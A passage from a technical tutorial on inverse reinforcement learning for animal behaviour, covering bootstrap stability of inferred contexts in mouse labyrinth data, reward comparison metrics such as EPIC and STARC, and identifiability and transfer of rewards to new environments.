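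With ten mice, a resample contains 6.5 different animals on average, and a context that only one mouse shows is missing from 35% of resamples. That is the right result if the claim is about mice in general. If the claim is about one animal, the modeller should resample its trips instead, in blocks of consecutive trips, because the animal is similarly thirsty on neighbouring trips. Ten further fits, each leaving out one mouse, show whether a single animal is responsible for a context. If the analysis includes a held-out score, all copies of a mouse must stay on the same side of the split, or the test set will contain trips from the training set.

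Fits can also differ because the optimiser stops at different solutions. To measure this, the modeller repeats step 3 several times on the original data with new random starts. Suppose the "home" policies from these repeats have an average correlation of 0.75, and those from different resamples have 0.74. Almost all the variation between resamples then comes from the optimiser, and the remedy is to use more starts. If the repeats correlate at 0.98 instead, that variation comes from the data.

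Starting every refit from the original solution keeps the contexts in the same order, but the optimiser may then stay near that solution when a different one fits the resample better, making the context look more stable than it is. The original solution can safely be added to the random starts, because the result from it is kept only if it fits best.

The main drawback is computing time. With ten starts each, 100 resamples take about three and a half days for PRISM and two weeks for DIRL, based on the 20 minutes Ashwood and colleagues needed for a single DIRL fit on a laptop.

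### Matching contexts between fits

Context 1 in one fit may be context 3 in the next. To match them, the modeller calculates how similar each context in one fit is to each context in the other, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The table below gives invented correlations between rewards, standardised as described in the next subsection.

| Original fit | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 |
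|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Home | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Explore | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Pairing "water" with refit 2, "home" with refit 1 and "explore" with refit 3 gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.50 = 2.15, the highest of the six possible totals. Taking the highest number first would instead pair "water" with refit 1, which leaves "home" with a poor match and a total of at most 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.70. Six contexts have 720 possible pairings, but a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all.

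The average correlation in the best pairing is 0.72, which seems respectable, but "explore" has barely reappeared. The table also shows that "water" resembles refit 1 more than it resembles its own match, so the two goal-directed contexts may not be clearly separate.

Duplicate maps complicate one-to-one matching. When Ashwood and colleagues fitted three maps to the thirsty mice, the third repeated the "water" map. Either copy could match "water" in a two-map refit, leaving the other without a match. The modeller should report that context as unmatched.

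Matching also makes any two fits look more alike than they are, because it picks the most favourable pairing. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, the method sorted 413 pen strokes from a macaque's drawings into 19 groups, and after matching, 89.8% of strokes agreed with their predefined types. The paper gives the chance level as 14.7%, which is higher than one in 19 (5.3%), presumably because of the matching. For contexts, the modeller can find the chance level by simulating data with only one reward, fitting the model to them repeatedly, and matching the fits. It also helps to match on one measure, such as which steps each context covers, and report another, such as how similar the rewards are.

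### Comparing rewards

A modeller should not compare raw rewards directly. In the corridor example, the original and shaped rewards give identical choices, but their correlation is only 0.13. Adding a constant to the rewards or changing their overall scale doesn't affect the correlation, but potential shaping can.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes all three. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

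$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the action leads to, while $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. Giving a state a potential lowers the reward for every transition out of it by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving the state cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels the corresponding change for transitions into a state, and the last term removes constants. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

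EPIC can remove shaping if the reward is a function of both the departure and the arrival state. HIQL and PRISM store one number for each state and action, which already includes the shaping for wherever the action leads. EPIC can't remove this shaping, because it averages over random next states, including ones the action never reaches. With uniform averaging, the EPIC distance between the two corridor columns is 0.84, which is larger than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

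Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, fix this by using the environment's dynamics. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of distances, and one simple version uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the long-run reward from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as wandering at random. The result says how much better or worse each action is than the wanderer's average. In the corridor, the two columns now agree exactly:

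| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Home to junction | 0 | −10 | 0.25 |
| Junction to home | 0 | 9 | −0.82 |
| Junction to water | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Stay at water | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Water to junction | 1 | 1 | −0.56 |

The last two steps divide each standard form by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it gives upper and lower bounds on how much value one can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and this loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC.

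STARC distance divides each reward by its size. This discards information that matters for situational rewards, since larger rewards make behaviour more predictable. The rewards of a very thirsty mouse and a slightly thirsty one could have a STARC distance of zero, so the modeller should report the size separately.

Estimation noise also inflates distances. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance by sampling. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0 and the maximum is 2. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly. In a small maze the modeller can calculate the distance exactly, but the rewards themselves are noisy, so it is more useful to compare distances with each other than to interpret one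 alone. Refits of "water" should be closer to one another than to refits of "home".

The result also depends on how much weight each state gets. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except for a large bonus at a spot that neither a random wanderer nor an expert often visits. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when weighted by the wanderer's visits, but 0.40 when weighted by a mixture of both their visits. The 0.40 is a better guide, because a policy trained on Mirage did very badly. In the labyrinth, weighting by the mice's own visits could hide such a difference, while equal weights let noise from rarely visited nodes dominate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity (2025)* describes a related problem: an exact EPIC calculation needs the reward for every transition. With 127 nodes and four actions, there are 64,516 combinations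 of departure, action and arrival, but only 508 of them can occur in a maze with fixed corridors.

### Comparing policies and visits instead

The rewards in HIQL and PRISM can reproduce any policy, so the reward table adds no information about the mouse beyond what is in the policy. For these methods, it is usually safer to compare policies than rewards. A simple measure of the difference between two fits is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities at each node, averaged over nodes in proportion to how often the mice visit them. If the mouse turns left 70% of the time in one fit and 50% in the other, the difference at that node is 0.2.

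Small differences in policy can add up along a route. A mouse that takes the correct turn with probability 0.95 at each of six forks reaches the port directly 74% of the time, while one with probability 0.90 does so 53% of the time. Simulating trips from each fitted policy and comparing how often the trips visit each node would reveal these cumulative differences.

Comparing policies is too weak a test when the reward is meant to apply in other environments. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the walker sometimes slips, the best policy for one of the rewards takes a longer route away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but comparing best policies in the original grid would show no difference.

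### Comparing context assignments

Two fits may have similar rewards but differ in when each reward was active. To check this, the modeller runs both fitted models on the same trajectories, assigns every step to its most probable context under each model, and calculates the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two sets of assignments. The ARI compares the fits on whether they put each pair of steps in the same context, so the context labels don't need to be matched between fits.

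Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of steps that the first fit assigns to context $i$ and the second to context $j$, with row totals $a_i$, column totals $b_j$ and $n$ steps in all. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

$E$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance, so the index averages 0 for unrelated assignments and is 1 for identical ones. Suppose two fits each label 60 of 100 steps "water" and 40 "home", and they agree on 50 of the water steps and 30 of the home steps. The fits agree on 80% of the steps, but the ARI is only 0.35, because contexts of these sizes would often coincide by chance.

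The ARI can still be high when a refit loses a rare context. If the original fit has contexts of 600, 350 and 50 steps, and a refit merges the smallest into the largest, the ARI is 0.88. Hennig developed a bootstrap for clustering that avoids this problem by scoring each original cluster separately. The score is the Jaccard coefficient between that cluster and the most similar one in the resample, which is the number of items in both clusters divided by the number in either. In the example, the two large contexts score 0.92 and 1, but the small one scores 50/650, or 0.08.

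*Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the R documentation for Hennig's software, suggests that a stable cluster should average at least 0.75 over the resamples. A cluster between 0.6 and 0.75 may reflect a pattern, but its membership is doubtful, and a cluster below 0.6 should not be trusted. These thresholds come from ordinary clustering, so they are only rough guides for contexts. Assigning each step to a single context also makes small changes in probability look like full disagreements. A step that is 51% "home" in one fit and 49% in another lowers both contexts' scores, so the probabilities are worth comparing too.

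### What published studies report

Refitting a multi-context model to resampled animals appears to be rare, and most published checks cover only part of the uncertainty. Ashwood and colleagues give 95% intervals for DIRL's time-varying weights in simulations. They calculate these intervals from the curvature of the log-posterior, which combines the fit to the data with a preference for slowly changing weights. The intervals are narrower when the log-posterior falls more sharply from its peak. The earlier standard error of 0.23, for the mouse that turns left on 73 of 100 visits, comes from the same calculation without a prior. The curvature is $100 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 = 19.7$, and $1/\sqrt{19.7}$ is 0.23.

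This calculation holds the reward maps fixed, so it ignores any error in the maps and its effect on the weights. It also describes only one peak, and another random start might find a different one. The intervals take the number of maps, the smoothness setting and the selection of similar trips as given, and do not allow for differences between mice. Bootstrapping the mice and repeating the selection would cover all of these.

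*Reusable Behavioral Motifs* uses a bootstrap in its analysis of macaque drawings. Its model recognised familiar strokes in 80.2% of cases, and resampling whole drawn characters gave an interval of 78.5% to 81.8%. But the model was trained only once, so the interval does not cover variation between training runs, as the paper notes.

The same paper compares its labyrinth rewards with those from other methods. Its model, MCD, and IQ-Learn both inferred rewards for water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration. The comparison also includes DIRL, the SWIRL rewards, a random map and a hand-made "perfect" map with one peak at the port, one at home and a uniform reward for exploration. The correlation coefficients appear only in a figure. According to the text, MCD's maps correlate more strongly than IQ-Learn's with both the SWIRL rewards and the hand-made map, and DIRL's also correlate strongly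 with both.

The one number in the text is a correlation of about 0.4 with the hand-made map, for both the MCD and the SWIRL rewards. The paper concludes from this that MCD recovers the main features of the SWIRL rewards, but the evidence is weak, because two maps that each correlate at 0.4 with a third can have any correlation with each other from −0.68 to 1. Correlation with a uniform map is also undefined, so the 0.4 presumably pools the three contexts and can't be used to check whether "explore" agrees.

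Gleave and colleagues argue that when several methods produce similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be correct. That depends on how independent the methods are. MCD and IQ-Learn both used SWIRL's division of the trajectories into contexts, so their agreement with SWIRL is weak evidence that the contexts are right. DIRL did not use that division, so its agreement is more informative, but it was fitted to trips from the same experiment.

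Sheng and colleagues could check stability without any new fits. Their five folds and three random seeds give 15 fits for each value of $K$, and the training sets of any two folds share three quarters of their data. Matching the contexts across seeds would show the variation from the optimiser, and matching across folds would add some of the variation from the data. The folds probably contain the same mice, so this test would be easier to pass than one that resampled animals, and failing it would be strong evidence against a context.

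### Stable contexts can still be wrong

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, by Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, shows that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters. It studies algorithms such as k-means, which places $k$ centres to minimise the total squared distance from the data points to their nearest centres. With enough data, these algorithms are stable whenever there is a single best solution, whether or not that solution corresponds to real groups. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means is stable at every $k$, even though there are no groups to find.

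In another of their examples, half the points lie between 0 and 4 and half between 12 and 16. At $k=3$, the algorithm has to split one of the two groups. When the groups are equal, the two splits are equally good, so the choice varies from sample to sample. If one group has slightly more points, splitting that one is always better, so $k=3$ becomes perfectly stable even though it is the wrong number of clusters. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later completed the theory for k-means in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, characterising stability by the number of optimal solutions.

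These theorems do not cover contexts that switch within a trajectory, but the same reasoning applies. If mice have two motives and spend more time seeking water than going home, a model with three contexts may split the water motive into two contexts in every resample.

A correct context can also be unstable. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that the share of data near the boundaries between clusters limits how unstable a clustering can be. For contexts, the boundary consists of steps that two rewards explain about equally well. If "home" and "explore" favour the same turn at most junctions, many steps lie there, and small changes in the data can move them from one context to the other. But Ben-David and von Luxburg also give examples of clusterings that are stable even though much of their data lies near the boundaries, so stability doesn't prove that contexts are well separated.

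Resampling also reproduces any bias that the whole dataset shares, such as the missing direction of travel in the circular-track example. The DIRL analysis has a subtler bias, because each trip by definition ends when the mouse returns to its cage, and the analysis filled out shorter trips with extra steps at home. For any animal, this would produce some rise in the weight of the "home" map towards the end of a trip. Both groups of mice show such a rise, and although the groups consist of different animals, their agreement is partly a result of how the trips were defined and prepared.

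### The bootstrap and the Bayesian posterior

Bayesian IRL measures uncertainty without resampling. It multiplies a prior distribution over rewards by the probability of the observed behaviour under each reward. The resulting posterior shows which rewards remain plausible. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments (2026)* describes versions for several rewards, including one by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf with a joint prior over rewards and policies.

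The posterior better reflects uncertainty about what behaviour can't determine than the bootstrap does. In the corridor, the potential of "home" has no effect on choices. A solver that favours small rewards will return nearly the same potential for every resample, so the bootstrap interval for the home reward will be narrow even though the data don't constrain that potential. A posterior with a broad prior stays broad in that direction, but this width comes entirely from the prior, and a narrow prior would make the posterior misleadingly narrow too.

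The bootstrap handles differences between animals better than a standard posterior, which treats all steps as independent once the reward and context are known. If ten mice have somewhat different rewards, 95,200 steps will still produce a very narrow posterior around a compromise between them. Resampling mice shows how much that compromise depends on which animals took part, although ten mice give only a rough estimate. A Bayesian model can include these differences, but the modeller has to specify their form in advance.

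Both approaches require matching the contexts. With three contexts, the posterior has six equivalent peaks, one for each order of the labels, and averaging over all six would give every context the same reward. A sampling algorithm may stay near one peak, which avoids this averaging but can also hide other solutions, much as DIRL's intervals do.

For either method, it is better to give intervals for quantities that are the same under equivalent rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models (2025)*, which covers a single reward, focuses on summaries such as the expected return under an alternative policy. For situational rewards, a suitable summary would be the difference in return, under the "water" reward, between a direct run to the port and a random walk from the same junction. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so it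 doesn't affect the difference.

Villin and colleagues calculate a confidence region for the reward from the curvature of the likelihood. They separate out the directions with zero curvature, in which the reward can change without affecting behaviour. When they combine several environments, a direction remains undetermined only if it has zero curvature in all of them. Observing more trips through the same maze therefore never reduces the set of undetermined directions, but changing the maze can.

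## Carrying the rewards to a new environment

Suppose a maze has one junction and two rooms. Turning left leads to room A, turning right leads to room B, and from either room the mouse can only go back to the junction. The mouse turns left 71% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, at least two rewards explain this. Being in room A could be worth 1 and everything else 0, or turning left at the junction could be worth 0.9 and everything else 0. Potential shaping converts the first reward into the second, so no amount of behaviour in this maze can distinguish them.

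Now the experimenter swaps the rooms, so that turning left leads to room B.

| Reward | Left turns, old maze | Left turns, rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Room A is worth 1 | 71% | 29% |
| Turning left is worth 0.9 | 71% | 71% |

Each turn in the new maze now provides 0.38 nats of evidence on average, so about eight turns give odds of 20 to 1.

In economics, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so their past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do afterwards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give this as the reason to look for the demonstrator's specific reward. Any reward that produces the same policy is enough to imitate the demonstrator in the old environment.

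The new environment has to change where actions lead. Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the labyrinth without changing the connections between its nodes, so their test ruled out scent trails but could not have distinguished between two rewards that produce the same policy.

### What one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much a single environment leaves undetermined. Take a demonstrator who follows the exponential choice rule and values states by the smoothed maximum. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v$ the value of each state:

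$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The behaviour determines the rewards except for one free number per state. A labyrinth model with four actions at each of 127 nodes has 508 rewards, so the policy fixes 381 degrees of freedom and leaves 127 open.

Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives $r = \log \pi$, which contains no information beyond the copied policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly do something similar, and so treat the demonstrator as if it considered only its next reward.

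HIQL's linear equations don't determine the average reward at a node, so that average depends on the solver. Zhu and colleagues use least squares, and a standard least-squares routine returns the smallest solution, in which the rewards at each node average zero. In the two-room maze, that solution is 0.45 for turning left, −0.45 for turning right and zero in both rooms. HIQL would therefore predict that the mouse keeps turning left after the swap. DIRL, whose rewards depend only on the state, would make room A worth 1 more than room B and predict that the mouse turns right. The data support both sets of rewards equally, and the predictions differ only because of the form each method gives its rewards.

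If the reward depends only on location, behaviour in one environment can be enough to identify it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates the condition for this, which comes from Cao and colleagues. A choice between two moves shows how their destinations compare, and a chain of such comparisons has to link every pair of states. In a record of moves between nodes, a mouse in a maze without loops always alternates between nodes at odd and even distances from the entrance. Its choices never compare an odd node with an even one, so they would not reveal a bonus on all the even nodes. DIRL's record includes a "stay" action, which supplies the missing comparison. DIRL's rewards could then be identifiable from one maze, but only if location is all that matters, which a second maze can test.

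### What a second environment adds

When the same reward operates in two environments, the formula above must give the same answer in both:

$$\log \pi_1 + v_1 - \gamma_1 P_1 v_1 = \log \pi_2 + v_2 - \gamma_2 P_2 v_2$$

There is one such equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state. The equations can never rule out adding a constant to the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This means that any change to the reward that can't be detected in one environment must be detectable in the other, unless it only adds a constant. Cao and colleagues had already found an equivalent condition, but theirs is hard to check for a particular pair of environments, whereas Rolland and colleagues' needs only a rank calculation.

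The two-room maze has three states, so the rank would have to be 5. The original and swapped mazes reach only 4. The mouse's behaviour in them shows which room it prefers, but not how much it likes rooms in general, because it still alternates between the junction and the rooms. If the second maze also lets one of the actions in room A keep the mouse there, the rank rises to 5. A modeller can do this calculation before building anything. Rolland and colleagues warn that it is less reliable if the dynamics are estimated, because small errors in the transition probabilities can easily change the rank.

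Observing two demonstrators with the same reward but different, known discount factors in a single environment can sometimes serve the same purpose as testing in a new environment. This is of little use with mice because nobody can set their discount factors.

Some rewards can't be identified from behaviour, however many environments we use. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the demonstrator does or where it is. Contexts in HIQL change this way, because the chance of switching depends only on the present context. If we treat the context as part of the state and add 5 to every reward in the "thirsty" context, the mouse collects the extra 5 whatever it does, so its choices stay the same in every maze. Its behaviour therefore can't show whether it is better off thirsty or tired. This doesn't matter as long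 as the contexts keep changing by themselves. But if the mouse can end its thirst by drinking, and plans for that, the arbitrary 5 gives it a reason not to drink.

### Rewards for outcomes and a different discount factor

The results so far assume that a reward depends only on the state and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also lets the reward depend on where the action leads, and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

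Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent trying to go right is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward could give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first reward encourages going right and the second discourages it. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that transitions which never occur can have any reward, and the first trip through a newly opened door is such a transition.

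Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward can have this form, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can, after any change in the dynamics, however slight, be as far apart as their version of the STARC distance permits. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues or Rolland and colleagues. Skalse and Abate say the theorem doesn't apply if rewards depend only on state and action, because there are then no outcomes to trade against each other. Restricting rewards in this way helps only if the demonstrator's true reward also depends only on state and action.

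They prove a similar result for the discount factor, and this one does matter for state-action rewards. Suppose an animal can go straight from a start to a goal or stop at a third place on the way. Raise the reward for going to the third place by $\gamma_1 X$ and lower the reward for the following step by $X$. The changes cancel at discount factor $\gamma_1$, but at $\gamma_2$ they shift the detour's value by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)X$. The labyrinth studies of PRISM and HIQL used 0.97 and 0.99. With $X=100$, moving a reward from 0.97 to 0.99 makes the detour worth 2 less, and an animal that was indifferent appears to take it only 12% of the time. A transfer test should therefore keep the discount factor used in fitting.

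### When the rank condition is not enough

Real demonstrations are finite, so the modeller can only find a reward under which the demonstrators look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can transfer badly to a new environment even if the rank condition holds.

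In their example, a demonstrator earns 1 for each step that begins in the good state and 0 for each step that begins in the bad state. In the first environment, the probability that the next step lands in the bad state is 75%, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, it is 25%, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount $\beta$. Since the actions hardly matter, the demonstrator chooses almost at random. A reward with the sign reversed, which penalises the good state, predicts almost the same behaviour, and it fits better as $\beta$ gets smaller. Yet the rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

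In a third environment, the good state is permanent, and in the bad state one action leads to the good state while the other stays put. The true reward makes the demonstrator cross over with probability 0.79 at each step, and the reversed reward makes it cross with probability 0.04. The suboptimality is about 4.81, where the best achievable value is about 16.2. (The formula printed for the third environment has the two states swapped, but the version described here is the one that gives 4.81.)

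The trouble is that the two training environments leave nearly the same changes invisible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first angle between the two sets of invisible changes is always zero, because both sets contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size says how comfortably. If the demonstrators' suboptimality under the inferred reward is at most $\hat\varepsilon$ in each training environment, then the suboptimality of acting on that reward in any new environment is at most

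$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the noise in the choices and the range of the rewards. Narrowing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. It is only useful for comparing pairs of environments, because for the exponential choice rule it contains a factor that can reach hundreds of millions with a discount factor of 0.9.

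A simulation supported the prediction about angles. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle, and the inferred rewards then transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also guarantee that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers, but only to similar environments, and part of the error doesn't shrink with more data. An experimenter who moves one wall slightly may therefore see good transfer even if the inferred reward is wrong. A convincing test needs to change the environment enough that wrong rewards fail.

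### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are usually hard to collect, so when environments are easy to change, it helps to choose them well. The active method of Villin and colleagues starts with a fixed set of available dynamics and a demonstrator whose reward is the same in all of them. It first cycles through the set to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, observes the demonstrator under them, and updates the estimate.

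A new environment is useful for the information it adds to what the modeller already knows. One that reveals a lot about the value of water can be a poor choice if earlier demonstrations have already established that value. Villin and colleagues prove that an environment's suboptimality is at most its remaining information gain multiplied by a term for the estimation error, so the current reward could fail worst in the environment with the most left to reveal.

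After $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, and provided that the first phase took up no more than half the rounds, the worst suboptimality over the available set shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}$$

$d_U$ is the number of independent quantities in the reward that the full set of dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ adjusts that number for noise. The rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available, although a larger set lengthens the first phase. Their analysis of cycling through the set indefinitely gives a similar rate, but with the number of dynamics in place of $d_U$. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only if there are more dynamics than quantities to learn.

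For dynamics outside the set, there is a second term, which only a better set of training environments can reduce, however many demonstrations there are. It comes from parts of the reward that affect choices in the new environment but in none of the old ones. For example, if the mouse has to alternate between junction and rooms in every training maze, this term covers the reward for lingering in a room, which could affect its choices in a new maze.

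Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each training set had ten dynamics, and each method observed 100 trajectories. They measured the worst suboptimality over 1,000 dynamics that no method had seen. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transfer about equally badly between all pairs of dynamics. In the "arbitrary" sets, some pairs are very similar and others very different. The table shows suboptimality multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

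| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first cycling phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method of designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin (cycling throughout) | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single policy trained to be robust across dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

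In both kinds of set, the reward inferred from one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's policy. Conditions were ideal, with a simulated demonstrator that had a reward and a model given the true noise level of its choices. A likely explanation is that the copied policy repeats choices that made sense in the original environment, while planning with a reward that the data only partly determine can produce new choices that serve its arbitrary parts. Every reward published for the labyrinth comes from one environment, so we can't assume that those rewards would transfer better than a table of turning frequencies.

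Using several environments doesn't automatically solve the problem either. On the arbitrary sets, round-robin scored 19.59 against 20.01 for copying, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the environments well. The best score, 12.63, came from the version that skips the first phase, and the guarantee doesn't cover that version. The guarantee probably doesn't explain the advantage over round-robin anyway, since there were only ten dynamics and the reward had 100 entries, one for each state and action.

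A second experiment used 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and up to three goals worth different amounts. Active choice needed only 20 trajectories to reach the suboptimality that round-robin reached with 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered evenly in these mazes, which showed that no ordinary cell was worth more than another. The equivalent test in the labyrinth would be to wall off the water port for a night. If the mice still favoured some corner, the "explore" reward would need to account for it. However, a thirsty mouse's motives may change when it has no water, unlike those of the simulated demonstrator.

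### Settling the ambiguity by assumption

Sometimes only one old environment and one new one are available. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of a reference action in every state, then examine how errors in estimating the other rewards carry over to the new environment.

The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so any error in the first stage affects the second. Hao and colleagues estimate both stages together, which cancels the direct effect of one kind of error. They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments, with giving none as the reference action. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, the average squared error in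 the estimated state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7, but the suboptimality of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

So a 92% reduction in value error improved the decisions by less than 2%. A transfer test should score behaviour, because large value errors may not affect it, and small ones may affect it a lot if they reverse a choice.

Carrying the rewards to a new environment depends heavily on the assumption about the reference action. For mice, the natural reference action is staying put, but fixing its reward at zero everywhere would rule out a reward for resting at home, which is presumably what a tired mouse wants. With several contexts, the modeller has to defend the assumption for each one. The guarantees also require the old demonstrations to cover the states that the new policy visits, and adding a wing to the maze would violate this requirement.

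### The switching rule has to transfer too

Most of this theory concerns a demonstrator with one reward. A model with several contexts can have the right rewards and still fail in a new maze because it switches between those rewards at the wrong moments.

Suppose a thirsty mouse always keeps going until it drinks, and the water port is six steps from the entrance. A Markov chain fitted to these trips gives the "thirsty" context an average length of six steps, so the context ends with probability 1/6 at each step. The experimenter then lengthens the route to 12 steps. The real mouse still walks to the port, but the model gives it only an 11% chance of staying thirsty for all 12 steps. The model's predictions for the second half of the route therefore come mostly from the "tired" reward, so they are poor even if the "thirsty" reward is perfect.

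A rule that depends on location, like SWIRL's, could learn that thirst ends at the port, and it would still work on the longer route. It would fail if it had tied the switch to the port's old node and the experimenter moved the port. PRISM's network summarises the whole trajectory, so it might learn to respond to drinking or just to the number of steps since the entrance. Drinking and step count coincide in the old maze, much as the two rewards do in the two-room maze.

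To check whether the switching rule is at fault, the modeller can keep the rewards fixed and refit only the rule on part of the new data. If the score on the rest rises close to that of a complete refit, the rewards have transferred but the rule has not. This works best with a simple rule, such as HIQL's table, which has two free probabilities for two contexts. A large network could mask a bad reward by switching to another context whenever the first one predicts badly. An experimenter can also set the context directly, for instance by withholding water for a day and then scoring only the first few junctions.

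### Four cells

The context can be new as well as the maze. A design with four cells separates the two kinds of novelty. As an example, an experimenter might fit a model to mice that have gone without water for either 0 or 24 hours, then test other mice in these conditions:

| | 0 or 24 hours without water | 12 hours without water |
|---|---|---|
| Old maze | Ordinary prediction for new mice | New context only |
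| Maze with walls moved | New dynamics only | Both new |

Behaviour may be harder to predict in one cell than in another, so raw scores aren't comparable across cells. It is better to compare each frozen model with a model refitted in the same cell and scored on held-out mice. The difference between their scores is the performance lost in transfer.

Suppose the gap is 0.01 per action in the old maze with old contexts, 0.02 with the new context, 0.15 with the new walls and 0.16 with both. The new walls are clearly the problem. The cause could be a reward that the old maze left undetermined, a switching rule that doesn't carry over, or habits. If the gap is large only with the new context (the right-hand column), the rewards carry over to the moved walls, but the model is wrong about how thirst changes them. If it is large only when both are new, that suggests the two interact, perhaps because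 moderately thirsty mice explore an altered maze more than very thirsty ones do. And if the gap is already large in the old maze with old contexts (the top left cell), the model doesn't generalise even to new mice under old conditions, and the other three cells provide little evidence about transfer.

Each cell needs its own mice, because a mouse that has learned the altered maze can no longer be tested fairly in the old one. Ten mice in each of the four cells would make 40 mice, plus those used for fitting, which is many more than any of the labyrinth studies had.

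### Predicting a context nobody has observed

A model with a fixed list of hidden contexts has nothing to offer for the 12-hour mice except a mixture of the rewards it already has. To predict a new context, the modeller needs something observable that describes it and a rule that turns this description into a reward. Researchers call this setting a contextual Markov decision process. With $h$ for the hours without water, a simple rule is

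$$r_h(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + h\, r_1(s,a)$$

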